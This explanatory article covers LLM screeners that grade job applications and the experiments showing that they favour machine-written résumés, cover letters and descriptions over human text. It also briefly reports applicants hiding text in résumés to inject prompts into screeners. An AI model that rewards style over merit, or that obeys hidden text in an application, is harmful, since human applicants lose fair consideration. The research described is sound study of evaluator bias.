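# Language model screeners and job applications written with language models

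## How do language models come to write and to read job applications?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model that has learned from large amounts of text to write text and answer questions about it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Many job applicants now use them to write résumés and cover letters, and many employers use similar models to sort applications, so an LLM may be the first to read an application that an LLM wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, see a similar pattern emerging in academic peer review, where researchers polish manuscripts with LLMs and some conferences and journals are experimenting with LLM help for reviewers. However, most of the evidence and most of the law concern jobs.

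The *writer model* is the model that someone used to write or revise an application. A *screener* is a model that an employer uses to score, rank or filter applications before a person decides.

### One application, from chatbot to shortlist

Someone applying for a payroll job opens a chatbot, pastes in an old résumé and the job advertisement, and asks for a version that fits. The writer model moves the relevant experience to the top, replaces some of the applicant's words with the advertisement's, corrects the grammar and drafts a cover letter. Each application takes minutes. Some applicants also automate the sending. The head of the hiring software firm Greenhouse told Fortune (2026) that for about $20 a job seeker can buy a tool that advertises automatic applications to every job on Greenhouse's platform.

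The résumé, usually a PDF, goes into the employer's applicant tracking system, the database where recruiters keep the applications for each vacancy. Software extracts the text from the file. The extracted text can differ from what a person sees on the page, and some applicants take advantage of this by adding hidden text. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) documents hidden text in résumés from the recruiting firm hireEZ.

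The extracted text then goes into a prompt, which is the screener's input. The prompt would typically also contain the job description, instructions from the employer or its software supplier, and a rubric that lists criteria with points for each. The applicant normally sees none of this. The screener returns a score or a grade, perhaps with a short summary of the candidate. Phenom sells such software, and its *State of AI & Automation for HR* (2026) lists analysing résumés and profiles "to grade candidate fit" among the uses. Zhang and colleagues name Greenhouse and Lever among the commercial systems with built-in AI résumé analysis. They also describe a research system, by Gan and colleagues, in which LLMs summarise, grade and rank résumés far faster than people can.

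Finally, a recruiter opens the vacancy, sees a shortlist or a long list ranked by score, and picks people to interview. Xu and colleagues point out that screening mistakes are asymmetric. A weak candidate who gets through takes up an interview slot, but the interviewer has a chance to notice, whereas a strong candidate whom the screener drops gets no further consideration.

Older screening software matched keywords. A recruiter specified "payroll" and "Excel", and the software checked whether the résumé contained them. An applicant who had written "ran monthly wages for 80 staff" would fail a search for "payroll", however good their experience. An LLM can connect the two phrases because it uses the whole text and draws inferences from context. This is an improvement, but an LLM's score can also change with tone, phrasing and polish, which don't affect a keyword filter. That makes it possible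 for LLM screeners to favour machine-written text, as they often do in laboratory tests.

### Scoring, comparing and ranking

An employer can put a screener to work in several ways, and the choice affects both the cost and the kind of error.

In *scoring*, the model rates each application separately against the rubric, say 7 out of 10, and software sorts the applications by score. The model reads each application only once, and nobody's score depends on who else applied. But the scale is coarse. With 250 applicants and ten possible scores, an average of 25 people share each score, and something unrelated to merit, such as time of arrival, may decide their order.

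In *pairwise comparison*, the model reads two applications side by side and picks the better one. It has to choose even where two scores would tie, so the method reveals small differences. It can also make them look bigger than they are, because a screener that picks the same résumé 80 times in 100 may be responding consistently to a very slight advantage. Comparing every pair of n applicants takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 32,131 for 254 applicants. This is more practical in research than in recruiting, though sorting methods can skip most of the pairs.

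In *batch ranking*, the model receives many applications in one prompt and returns them in ranked order. This takes few model calls, but an applicant's rank can depend on which other applications are in the prompt and the order in which they all appear.

### How researchers test a screener

The basic measure of a screener's effect is the *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants whom the screener advances. Suppose 200 people apply with a chatbot's help and 200 without, and the screener advances 40 of those who had help and 24 of those who didn't. The selection rates are 20% and 12%. This difference doesn't show that the screener rewards chatbot prose, because the people who used a chatbot may also have been better candidates.

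A *correspondence experiment* deals with that problem by sending evaluators applications that differ in only one feature and comparing the outcomes. Economists have long used the method to detect discrimination by human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), for example, answered real job advertisements with invented résumés and varied the name. Veldanda and colleagues (2023), whose work Xu and colleagues review, adapted that experiment to AI-driven hiring and varied features including race, gender, pregnancy and political affiliation.

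Xu and colleagues applied the design to authorship. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was in wide use, generated alternative versions of each with several LLMs, and then had LLMs evaluate the results. Authorship is harder to isolate than a name because a rewrite affects every sentence and may add clarity, or a skill that the candidate never had. The meaning of the findings therefore depends largely on how well the experimenter keeps the content fixed.

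Using a language model to grade texts is called LLM-as-a-judge, a name that comes from Zheng and colleagues (2023). They found that strong models such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on multi-turn conversations. However, the order of two answers in the prompt could affect the verdict, and the judges were biased towards longer answers.

Order is the easier of the two to handle. Let p be the chance that a screener picks résumé A over résumé B based on their contents, and let δ be the boost a résumé gets from coming first. The screener then picks A with probability p + δ when A comes first and p − δ when A comes second. An experimenter who always puts the machine-written résumé first will measure p + δ, so with δ = 0.1 the screener will seem to prefer the machine-written résumé 60% of the time even when the two are equally good. Randomising the order, or testing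 each pair in both orders and averaging the results, cancels the boost and leaves p.

Shuffling does not control for length, because a text is the same length wherever it appears in the order. If a chatbot tends to return a longer résumé than it received, and the screener scores longer résumés higher, the result will look like a preference for machine writing. Experimenters control for this by asking the writer model to keep to the original word count, by comparing only texts of similar length, or by including length in the statistical analysis. An employer who ranks a batch once, in whatever order the files arrived, controls for neither order nor length.

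### How many applicants use AI

The best figure from outside the software industry is for students. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), a US body for campus careers staff and recruiters, surveyed more than 1,860 graduating seniors between March and May 2026. NACE's *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026) reports that 46% had used AI in their job search. NACE's figure for the class of 2025 was 33%.

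Some seniors who use AI in a job search use it only to prepare for interviews, not to write applications. Of the 2025 seniors who used AI in their search, 64.8% had help with a cover letter and 61.6% with a résumé. For each kind of document, that is about one in five of all the seniors who responded. NACE gives this breakdown only for 2025, but the share of 2026 seniors whose résumés passed through a writer model is probably well under 46%.

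Companies that sell hiring or writing software report that anywhere from a third to three quarters of applicants use AI. *36% of Job Seekers Use AI in Their Search* (2026) reports the results of Gdoc.io's survey of 500 US job seekers. Symplicity surveyed over 2,200 students for *The AI-Assisted Applicant* (2026) and found that 74% used AI somewhere in the recruiting process. A Greenhouse survey covered by Fortune (2025) found that three in four US job seekers polish their applications with it. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) gives 71% for résumés, but the company surveyed hiring managers, who know only what applicants disclose or what they think they can spot. In a NACE survey, 43.4% of 159 employers said they had detected AI-generated applications and another 35.2% were unsure. The NACE figures deserve more weight because the software companies all profit from the impression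 that AI is everywhere in hiring, though American students are not typical of all job seekers.

### How many applications arrive

The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), whose members recruit graduates and school leavers, has collected application numbers in Britain since 1991, an unusually long record. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy in 2025, up 14% in a year, compared with 38 two decades ago. The 2025 survey covered 155 large companies, which received more than 1.8 million applications in total, according to Times Higher Education's *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (2025). The student journalist Brooks (2026), in *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up*, puts the average at 141 in 2026, up from 86 in 2023.

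Tyler lists easier applications through AI as one of four causes of the rise in applications per vacancy, beside a tight labour market, a habit of applying first and deciding later, and employers' own efforts to widen access. The labour market may be the largest of these in 2025, when graduate hiring at the surveyed companies fell 8%. If vacancies fell by 8% while applications per vacancy rose by 14%, total applications grew by only about 5% (0.92 × 1.14 ≈ 1.05), and fewer jobs account for more than half of the rise in the ratio. The ratio hardly moved in 2026, when graduate jobs stabilised (ISE, 2026), which fits this explanation, although ISE also describes record applications and misuse of AI as disrupting recruitment.

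American figures come mostly from the recruiting platforms' own data, and they are higher:

- Greenhouse has about 254 applicants per advertised job, according to Fortune.
- Employ, another software firm, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025 and 207.2 in 2024, as HR Dive reported.
- Ashby counts applications per hire, a different measure, and Axios (2026) gives its figure as roughly 291, up from about 100 in early 2021.

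Applications are spread unevenly across jobs, which averages like these don't show. In data from the hiring software firm Metaview, the mean for jobs opened in 2026 was 180.6 applications, but the median was 45. Half of the jobs therefore drew few enough applications for one person to read in a day or so. The median for jobs opened in 2022 was 5, so applications have increased for ordinary vacancies too.

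### How many employers screen with AI, and whether the software rejects anyone

SHRM, the US-based professional association for human resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents (1,908 according to the main text, 1,722 according to the methods note), 39% worked in organisations that use AI in human resources, and 27% in organisations that use it for recruiting. Recruiting here includes scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share of organisations that screen applications with AI is presumably smaller. An applicant's chance of being screened with AI may be higher than that share, because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use AI in human resources (60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees do, against 33% of those with fewer than 100).

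Surveys by vendors again give higher figures. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) summarises a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells a résumé builder. Of those polled, 79% said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% said they use it to screen or rank applications.

The same poll distinguishes tools that rank applicants from tools that reject them, which the headline figures do not. When asked how much the software decides, 32% of the managers said that AI recommends or ranks candidates while people make all the final decisions. Another 19% said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, so about a quarter described some form of automatic rejection.

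A different survey of hiring managers produced a much higher figure. *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (WICPA, 2026), a notice on an accountants' association website, reports that 65% said AI rejects applicants before any person reviews them. The notice does not name the surveyor or give the wording of the question. Some managers may have counted simple knock-out rules, such as a required licence, which don't need a language model. The Resume Genius figure is safer to rely on because it comes with a stated sample and a breakdown of answers.

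Even so, the difference between ranking and rejecting applicants is smaller in practice than in a questionnaire. A recruiter who receives 254 ranked applications and reads just the top 40 has rejected the other 214 unread, although the software only sorted them. Recruiters seem uneasy about this. In survey figures that Axios reported in August 2026, only 21% were "very confident" that their systems were not weeding out qualified candidates.

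## Do language model screeners prefer machine-written text to human text?

In most laboratory tests, language model screeners prefer machine-written text, often by a wide margin. This could be an *AI-over-human preference*, where a screener tends to choose text from any language model over human text about the same candidate, or a *self-preference*, where it rates text from its own model above equally good text from another source. The difference matters to applicants because any chatbot will help them if the screener has an AI-over-human preference, but if it has a self-preference, they would do best to guess which model the employer uses. The main experiment on résumés, by Xu and colleagues, compares each screener's own text with human text, so either preference could explain its results.

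### The résumé experiment

The résumés came from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website, and covered 24 occupations. Xu and colleagues replaced only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which candidates describe themselves. They gave a writer model the rest of the résumé and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words.

The same model then acted as the screener. It received two summaries of one candidate, the candidate's own and the one it had generated, in random order. The prompt asked for the stronger résumé based on "relevance, skills, and experience" and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. Nine models took this test: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo from OpenAI, three of Meta's LLaMA models, Mistral-7B, Qwen 2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. (A number such as 72B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.)

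The word limit was meant to keep length from favoring the writer models' summaries. It roughly matches the range for the middle half of the human summaries, which was 32 to 84 words. About half of the human summaries were shorter or longer than that, including one of 1,216 words, so many pairs still differed in length and the statistical analysis had to correct for it.

### What an 82% preference means

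The simpler of the two measures is the raw difference in selection rates, which fairness researchers call statistical parity:

raw difference = P(screener picks it | own text) − P(screener picks it | human text)

The screener picks exactly one summary from each pair, so if it picks its own text in a share q of the pairs, it picks the other summary in a share 1 − q. The raw difference between these shares is 2q − 1, which is zero for a screener with no preference. Eight of the nine models had raw differences between 26% and 98%, which means they picked their own text in 63% to 99% of pairs.

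A model could score highly on this measure just because it writes better summaries than the candidates do. The other measure, equal opportunity, looks only at the better text in each pair:

adjusted difference = P(screener picks it | own text, better text) − P(screener picks it | human text, better text)

Suppose a screener picks its own summary in 95% of the pairs where its own is better, but picks the human summary in only 15% of the pairs where the human summary is better. The adjusted difference is 80 percentage points, which the quality of the writing can't explain.

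Quality isn't directly observable, so Xu and colleagues approximated it with a regression and, separately, with human judges. The regression predicts the screener's choice from measurable features of the two summaries, such as word count, use of pronouns, emotional tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. It also estimates a bonus, β, for text from the screener's own model. If two summaries have identical features, the odds that the screener picks its own are e^β to 1, which gives

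adjusted difference = e^β/(1 + e^β) − 1/(1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305 and e^β is about 10, so it picks its own summary about 10/11 (91%) of the time and the human one about 1/11 (9%) of the time. The adjusted difference is about 82 percentage points.

The adjusted differences for the larger models range from 67% to 82%, and people often misread them as the share of the time that a screener picks its own text. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) says that screeners favour their own résumés "67–82% of the time". A press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), calls the figures "self-preference rates", which invites the same mistake. A screener that picked its own text 82% of the time would have a difference of only 64 points. The adjusted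 differences correspond to rates of 83% to 91%.

Xu and colleagues add to the confusion by describing their raw differences as screeners being "between 26% and 98% more likely" to select their own text. GPT-4o's adjusted split is 91 to 9, a difference of 82 percentage points. If it were 82% more likely to select its own text, the split would be about 65 to 35. Both misreadings make the measured preference look weaker than it was.

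### Extra facts or different wording?

The candidate's summary and the machine's summary didn't always contain the same facts. In one pair that Xu and colleagues print, the candidate hopes for a customer service job and mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for solving network problems. GPT-4o's version mentions a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. A screener that sees only these two summaries has a good reason to pick GPT-4o's, regardless of writing style. A recruiter with the full résumé could find the degree whichever summary it included. The regression only partly corrects for this, by measuring how closely a summary matches the rest of the résumé.

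A second version of the experiment dealt with the problem more directly. The writer models had to polish the wording of the candidate's own summary without adding or removing any claims, which is also closer to how many applicants use a chatbot. The changes could be slight. For example, GPT-4o changed "Solid team player with proven ability to establish rapport with clients" to "A solid team player, skilled in establishing rapport with clients".

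The table converts the regression results from both versions into the percentage of pairs in which each screener would pick its own text over human text with the same measured features. A screener with no preference would pick its own text in 50% of pairs.

| Model | Picks its own new summary | Adjusted difference | Picks its own revision | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 82 points | 74% | 49 points |
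| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 89% | 79 | 84% | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 89% | 78 | 73% | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 72 | 82% | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 68 | 77% | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83% | 67 | 82% | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 28 | 63% | 26 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 56% | 12 | 52% | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 49% | −1 | 47% | −6 |

The preference is weaker for revised summaries but still large. GPT-4o's odds of picking its own text fall from about 10 to 1 to about 3 to 1, while GPT-4-turbo's hardly change. Some of the fall may be due to the missing extra facts, and some may be because a light revision leaves the two versions more alike. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

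The writer models also didn't always follow the instructions. In a printed example, LLaMA 3.2-1B added a claim of "driving business growth" to a summary about customer service. GPT-4o's revision of the same summary stays close to the original, so this is less of a concern for the larger models. For an applicant who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, the revision figures are a better guide than the better-known 67% to 82%.

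LLaMA 3.2-1B's apparent fairness may only be noise. Authorship and the text features together explain almost none of its choices between new summaries, as one would expect if the model were answering almost at random.

### What the human judges preferred

For the other check on quality, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person compared 30 pairs of summaries without being told who or what had written them. Nine people compared human summaries with machine summaries, with three assigned to each model (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B). The other nine compared machine summaries with each other.

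All three models consistently picked their own summary over the candidate's, even in pairs where the human judges had preferred the candidate's. This supports the regression, because what people consider better writing can't explain those choices.

However, three people with 30 pairs each make at most 90 judgements per model, and only those in which the person preferred the human text count here. The researchers resampled these judgements 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, but resampling can't show what other people would have preferred. The people and the models also had different tasks. The people had a link to the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, whereas the models saw only the summaries and chose the stronger candidate. If a person preferred an accurate summary and a model preferred an impressive one, they would disagree even if neither cared about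 style.

### From pairs to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists to estimate how the preference could affect hiring. In each run, they drew five candidates from one occupation and put two summaries of each into a shuffled pool, the candidate's own and one written by the screener's model. The screener chose four of the ten summaries for interview. A screener with no preference would choose two of each kind on average. They ran this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B as screeners.

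Averaged over the three screeners, candidates who used the screener's model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and the automotive trade.

Xu and colleagues don't give a formula for these percentages, and there are two plausible readings. If "60% more likely" is a ratio, machine-written summaries took about 2.5 of the four places and human ones about 1.5. If it is a difference between selection rates, like the other measures in the experiment, machine-written summaries took 3.5 places and human ones half a place. At the 23% end, machine-written summaries took about 2.2 places under the first reading and 2.6 under the second.

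Neither reading predicts what would happen with a real vacancy. The pool contained two versions of every candidate, so the screener could fill all four places without having to compare one person's experience with another's. Real applicants differ in experience, so style has less influence on who is chosen. Exactly half of the applications also used the screener's own model, which an employer would rarely see. The prompt asked for the candidates who were the best fit "for the role" but didn't describe a role.

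### Whole résumés and newer models

The missing job description is a weakness of the paired comparisons too. A real screener typically has the full résumé and the job's requirements, so it has more than style to judge by. But a writer model can also tailor an application to a job advertisement, which could increase the advantage of machine-written text.

Some evidence suggests that wording matters even when the screener has the full résumé. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced several versions of each résumé with the same qualifications, including one with AI-polished prose. Small open models scored each résumé separately against a rubric for the occupation, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates. When both résumés in a pair changed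 from the plain version to the polished one, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in 40% of pairs.

The changed verdicts show that the screener is unstable, but they don't show that it prefers polished résumés. Both résumés in a pair received the same treatment, and the 40% of verdicts that changed include changes from a tie to a win or the reverse. A jumbled layout, which nobody would expect a screener to prefer, changed even more verdicts (47%).

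Pagan and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on cover letters. Language models wrote all the letters, so the experiment has no human text for comparison. The screeners favoured some writer models over others, but much less when they also saw the candidate's CV. The most favoured model gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale when the screeners saw only the letter, and the largest gain was 0.12 points when they saw both. If the preference for machine text over human text shrinks in the same way, tests that show only a summary exaggerate it considerably.

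Xu and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, and an employer who buys a screener now will probably get a much more capable one. The larger models showed the preference more strongly than the small ones, so the results give no reason to expect it to fade as models improve. But this is weak evidence about newer models, because developers have since changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

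### Products, papers and films

An experiment outside hiring has a better comparison with human taste. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five language models to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options in each pair were the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. The human descriptions were real advertisements from an online shop, published abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. The same five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote the machine descriptions.

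The product test controls the facts most carefully. GPT-4 first reduced each human advertisement to a plain list of features, and the writer models worked only from that list. For papers, the writer models had the full text without the abstract. They also had a word limit, because their abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, they had only the title and year and had to rely on what they had learned in training, so the human and model summaries could easily differ in content.

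Laurito and colleagues also gave the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item. The assistants didn't know which descriptions were machine-written. Laurito and colleagues count a preference as bias only to the extent that models choose machine-written descriptions more often than people do.

| Item and writer model | People chose the machine's text | Models chose the machine's text | Gap |
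|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The gap between people's and models' preferences is widest for products. People mostly preferred the human-written advertisements, while the models mostly preferred the machine-written ones. Extra information is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the test controls the facts best for products. The gap is much smaller for papers and films, and it disappears for film text written by GPT-3.5. It varies so much between kinds of text that none of these figures can be used to estimate the gap for résumés.

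There were only six judges for each kind of item, and they were research assistants, not shoppers or film buyers. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agree that the comparison needs larger and more diverse groups. They were answering a letter by Yu (2025), *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, which points out that none of the texts carried an author label, so the models may not have been responding to AI authorship as such. The models may instead have been responding to features of style that AI-written texts share, as the reply accepts, but the practical effect is the same for a person whose text loses.

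The models' habit of favouring one position also affects these results. Every pair appeared in both orders, which stops position from favouring either writer. It doesn't stop position from hiding a preference. If a judge decides a share s of pairs by position alone and picks the machine's text in a share p of the rest, the average over both orders is

observed share = 0.5s + (1 − s)p

Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that decides 80% of pairs by position and picks the machine's text in 90% of the others. The judge then picks the machine's text in only 58% of all pairs. A re-analysis by Żatuchin (2026), *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found that position can matter that much in practice. In the runs that recorded the order, the share of items that a judge decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

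### Its own text, or any model's?

Laurito and colleagues' design can separate self-preference from AI-over-human preference, because every model judged human text against text from all five models. Żatuchin used their public data to do this. For each kind of item, the results form a square grid with five writer models and five judges, and each cell holds the share of choices that went to the machine's text. Żatuchin modelled the share for writer i and judge j as

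share = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ (if i and j are the same model)

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how well writer i's text does across all judges, and bⱼ is how strongly judge j favours machine text in general. The remaining term, γ, is the extra share that a model gives to its own text. In a complete grid, γ is the average of the five cells where a model judges its own text minus the average of the other twenty.

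For products, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a difference (γ) of 1.3 percentage points. γ is −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Over all three it is 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval, −0.8 to 4.6, includes zero. To see how easily chance could produce this result, Żatuchin shuffled which judge counted as "the same model" for each writer. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17 gave a γ at least as large as the real one.

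The sample was large enough to have a 97% chance of detecting an average self-preference of 5 points, but too small to rule out one of 2 or 3 points. The five judges each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. In these data, the judges' preference is almost entirely for machine text in general rather than for their own.

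Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question affects its business. But the analysis uses public data, and its rebuilt figures match the published ones in all 75 cells. The more serious limit is that it covers five older models and no job applications.

Studies of self-preference on other tasks, from the 2026 work that Żatuchin reviews, also give mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Guey and Bougault found no self-preference in models from four developers when a program could check which answers were valid, although their test could have missed effects of less than 13 points. Both studies compared a model's own text with another model's, so they don't contradict the preference for machine text over human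 text.

In the résumé experiment, GPT-4o picked its own summary over the candidate's 91% of the time, but it may do the same with a summary from almost any capable model. Self-preference was weaker and less consistent when the experiment compared summaries from different models, which fits that explanation. Applicants who used the employer's model had a shortlisting advantage of 23% to 60% over those who used no model, and applicants who use a different chatbot may get much of that advantage too.

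## Does it matter which language model an applicant used?

The model an applicant uses affects their score, but only slightly when the screener can also read the CV. In the largest test, by Pagan and colleagues, the most favoured models gained about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. Even a small advantage can decide the outcome for applicants near the cut-off. Letters from small models that run on a home computer did noticeably worse than the rest.

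### Three models judge each other

Xu and colleagues gave three of their screeners pairs of machine-written summaries of the same candidate, one by the screener's own model and one by another model. The table shows how often each screener picked its own model's summary. The adjusted columns come from the same kind of regression as before and estimate how often it would do so if the two summaries had identical measured features.

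| Screener | Other writer model | New summaries, raw | New summaries, adjusted | Revisions, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 64% | 56% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 85% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | 31% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 73% | 52% | 37% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | GPT-4o | 51% | 48% | 67% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 51% | 53% |

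GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own, so an applicant who guessed that an employer used GPT-4o would have done better to use DeepSeek-V3 than GPT-4o. For new summaries, the adjusted share of comparisons in which the three screeners picked their own summary over another model's ranged from 41% to 58%. Against human text, the same screeners picked their own summaries 86% to 91% of the time.

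The revisions show how a shared preference can look like self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA both picked their own revisions over GPT-4o's by a clear margin, but GPT-4o also picked the other models' revisions over its own. All three screeners disfavoured GPT-4o's revisions, possibly because GPT-4o changed the candidate's wording less, as it did in the printed example.

The check against human judges produced a different result again, with a self-preference of 13 points for LLaMA against GPT-4o and no significant self-preference for the other two screeners. The published confidence interval for LLaMA's figure is one point wide, which is far too narrow because each comparison rests on at most 90 human judgements. A margin of error of about 20 points either way would be more realistic.

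### Eleven writers and nine screeners

Three models are too few for a ranking. Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters and had nine of them also act as screeners. They took ten real job advertisements, ranging from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and real CVs from the same public collection that Xu and colleagues used.

For each job, the researchers used software to rank CVs by how similar they were in meaning to the advertisement, then chose 50 candidates. The 25 closest matches formed a strong group, and 25 from the middle of the ranking formed a weaker one. The researchers left out obviously unsuitable candidates because the screeners had easily rejected such candidates in early trials, regardless of the letter.

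Nine of the writer models were hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, meaning they run on a company's servers. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, ran locally and are small enough for a good laptop. Each model wrote one letter for every candidate. With fifty candidates for each of ten jobs, the eleven models wrote 5,500 letters in total. They were told to aim for 350 to 400 words and to leave out anything they couldn't confirm from the CV. Many letters were too short. Most models averaged 340 to 370 words, and DeepSeek-R1-8B averaged only 288. Every letter ended "Sincerely, Alexis" to avoid indicating the applicant's gender.

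The nine hosted models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, four times each, under three conditions:

- With the CV alone, there were 500 candidates, nine screeners and four runs, or 18,000 evaluations.
- With the letter alone, there were 5,500 letters, nine screeners and four runs, or 198,000 evaluations.
- With the CV and letter together, there were another 198,000, for a total of 414,000.

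Based only on CVs, with no model-written text, the screeners gave strong candidates an average score of 4.20 and weaker ones 1.95, and they largely agreed on which candidates were better. Based only on model-written letters, the averages were 6.05 and 4.16. On average, weaker candidates therefore scored about as well on their letters as strong candidates did on their CVs. When the screeners had both documents, the averages fell to 4.83 and 2.71.

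### The ranking of writer models

The main measure is the preference gap, which compares letters for the same candidate:

preference gap = average over candidates of (score with this writer's letter − the screener's average score across all eleven letters)

If a screener gives a candidate 5.4 with one model's letter and an average of 5.0 across letters from all eleven models, that model's letter scored 0.4 points above the candidate's average. The candidate's merits cancel out in the subtraction because they are the same in both numbers.

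With the letter alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average gap across the nine screeners, at +0.45, followed by GPT-4o-mini (+0.44) and Gemini 3 Flash (+0.36). Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, at −0.53, so the top and bottom models were almost a point apart. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5-mini, the successor to GPT-4o-mini, had a gap of −0.12.

Once the screeners could see the CV, the largest average gap fell to +0.12, shared by GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed at +0.10, and GPT-4o-mini dropped from +0.44 to −0.05. The two local models still ranked lowest. Strong candidates scored 2.12 points more than weaker ones in this condition, so the best choice of writer model made about 6% as much difference as being a strong rather than a weaker candidate.

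The screeners also agreed much less about which letter was best when they had the CV. The average correlation between their rankings of the models that wrote the letters fell from 0.63 to 0.27, while their rankings of the candidates stayed closely aligned. Such a ranking is of little use to an applicant who doesn't know which screener an employer uses, except perhaps for avoiding the models at the bottom.

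These effects look tiny beside the percentages from Xu and colleagues, partly because forced choices can make a slight advantage look large. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare a pair of good answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, and also score each answer separately. On the median task, a judge gave the same verdict about 95% of the time. Yet the average difference between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. One judge tended to favour the answer that came first, so some of that consistency may have come from the order of the answers.

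Pagan and colleagues also used their scores to compare letters head to head, counting a tie as half a win and excluding any screener that had written one of the two letters. With the CV visible, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each won 56% of their comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the weakest hosted model at 47%. The two local models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, won 42% and 36%. They account for most of the spread, since the hosted models are fairly close together.

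### Which screeners are most sensitive?

Some screeners use more of the ten-point scale than others, so Pagan and colleagues compared them by rank. For each candidate, they ranked the eleven letters by the screener's scores. If a screener has no consistent preference, every writer's average rank will be close to 6, the middle rank. The sensitivity score adds up how far each writer's average rank is from 6, in either direction. It is 0 for a perfectly neutral screener and 30 for one that puts the writers in the same order every time.

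With the letter alone, the nine screeners had similar sensitivity scores, from 9.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 11.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the CV as well, the scores ranged from 6.3 to 14.9, and the order changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from the most sensitive screener to the least. DeepSeek V3.2 became the most sensitive, rising from 10.7 to 14.9 while most screeners' scores fell.

Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so a hundredth of a point can count as much as a whole point. A second measure is the share of the explainable variation in a screener's scores that comes from the writer model. It gave a different order for the letter-only test, with GPT-4o-mini (19%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (18%) the most sensitive and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the least (7.5%). The two measures agreed when the CV was visible, with DeepSeek V3.2 the most sensitive (4%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash the least (0.4%). Employers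 who want a neutral screener should compare screeners on complete applications, because a test on letters alone could lead them to choose the wrong one.

DeepSeek V3.2 placed letters by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini about two places above the middle on average, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B about three places below. Its sensitivity to which model wrote a letter was therefore not mainly a preference for its own writing.

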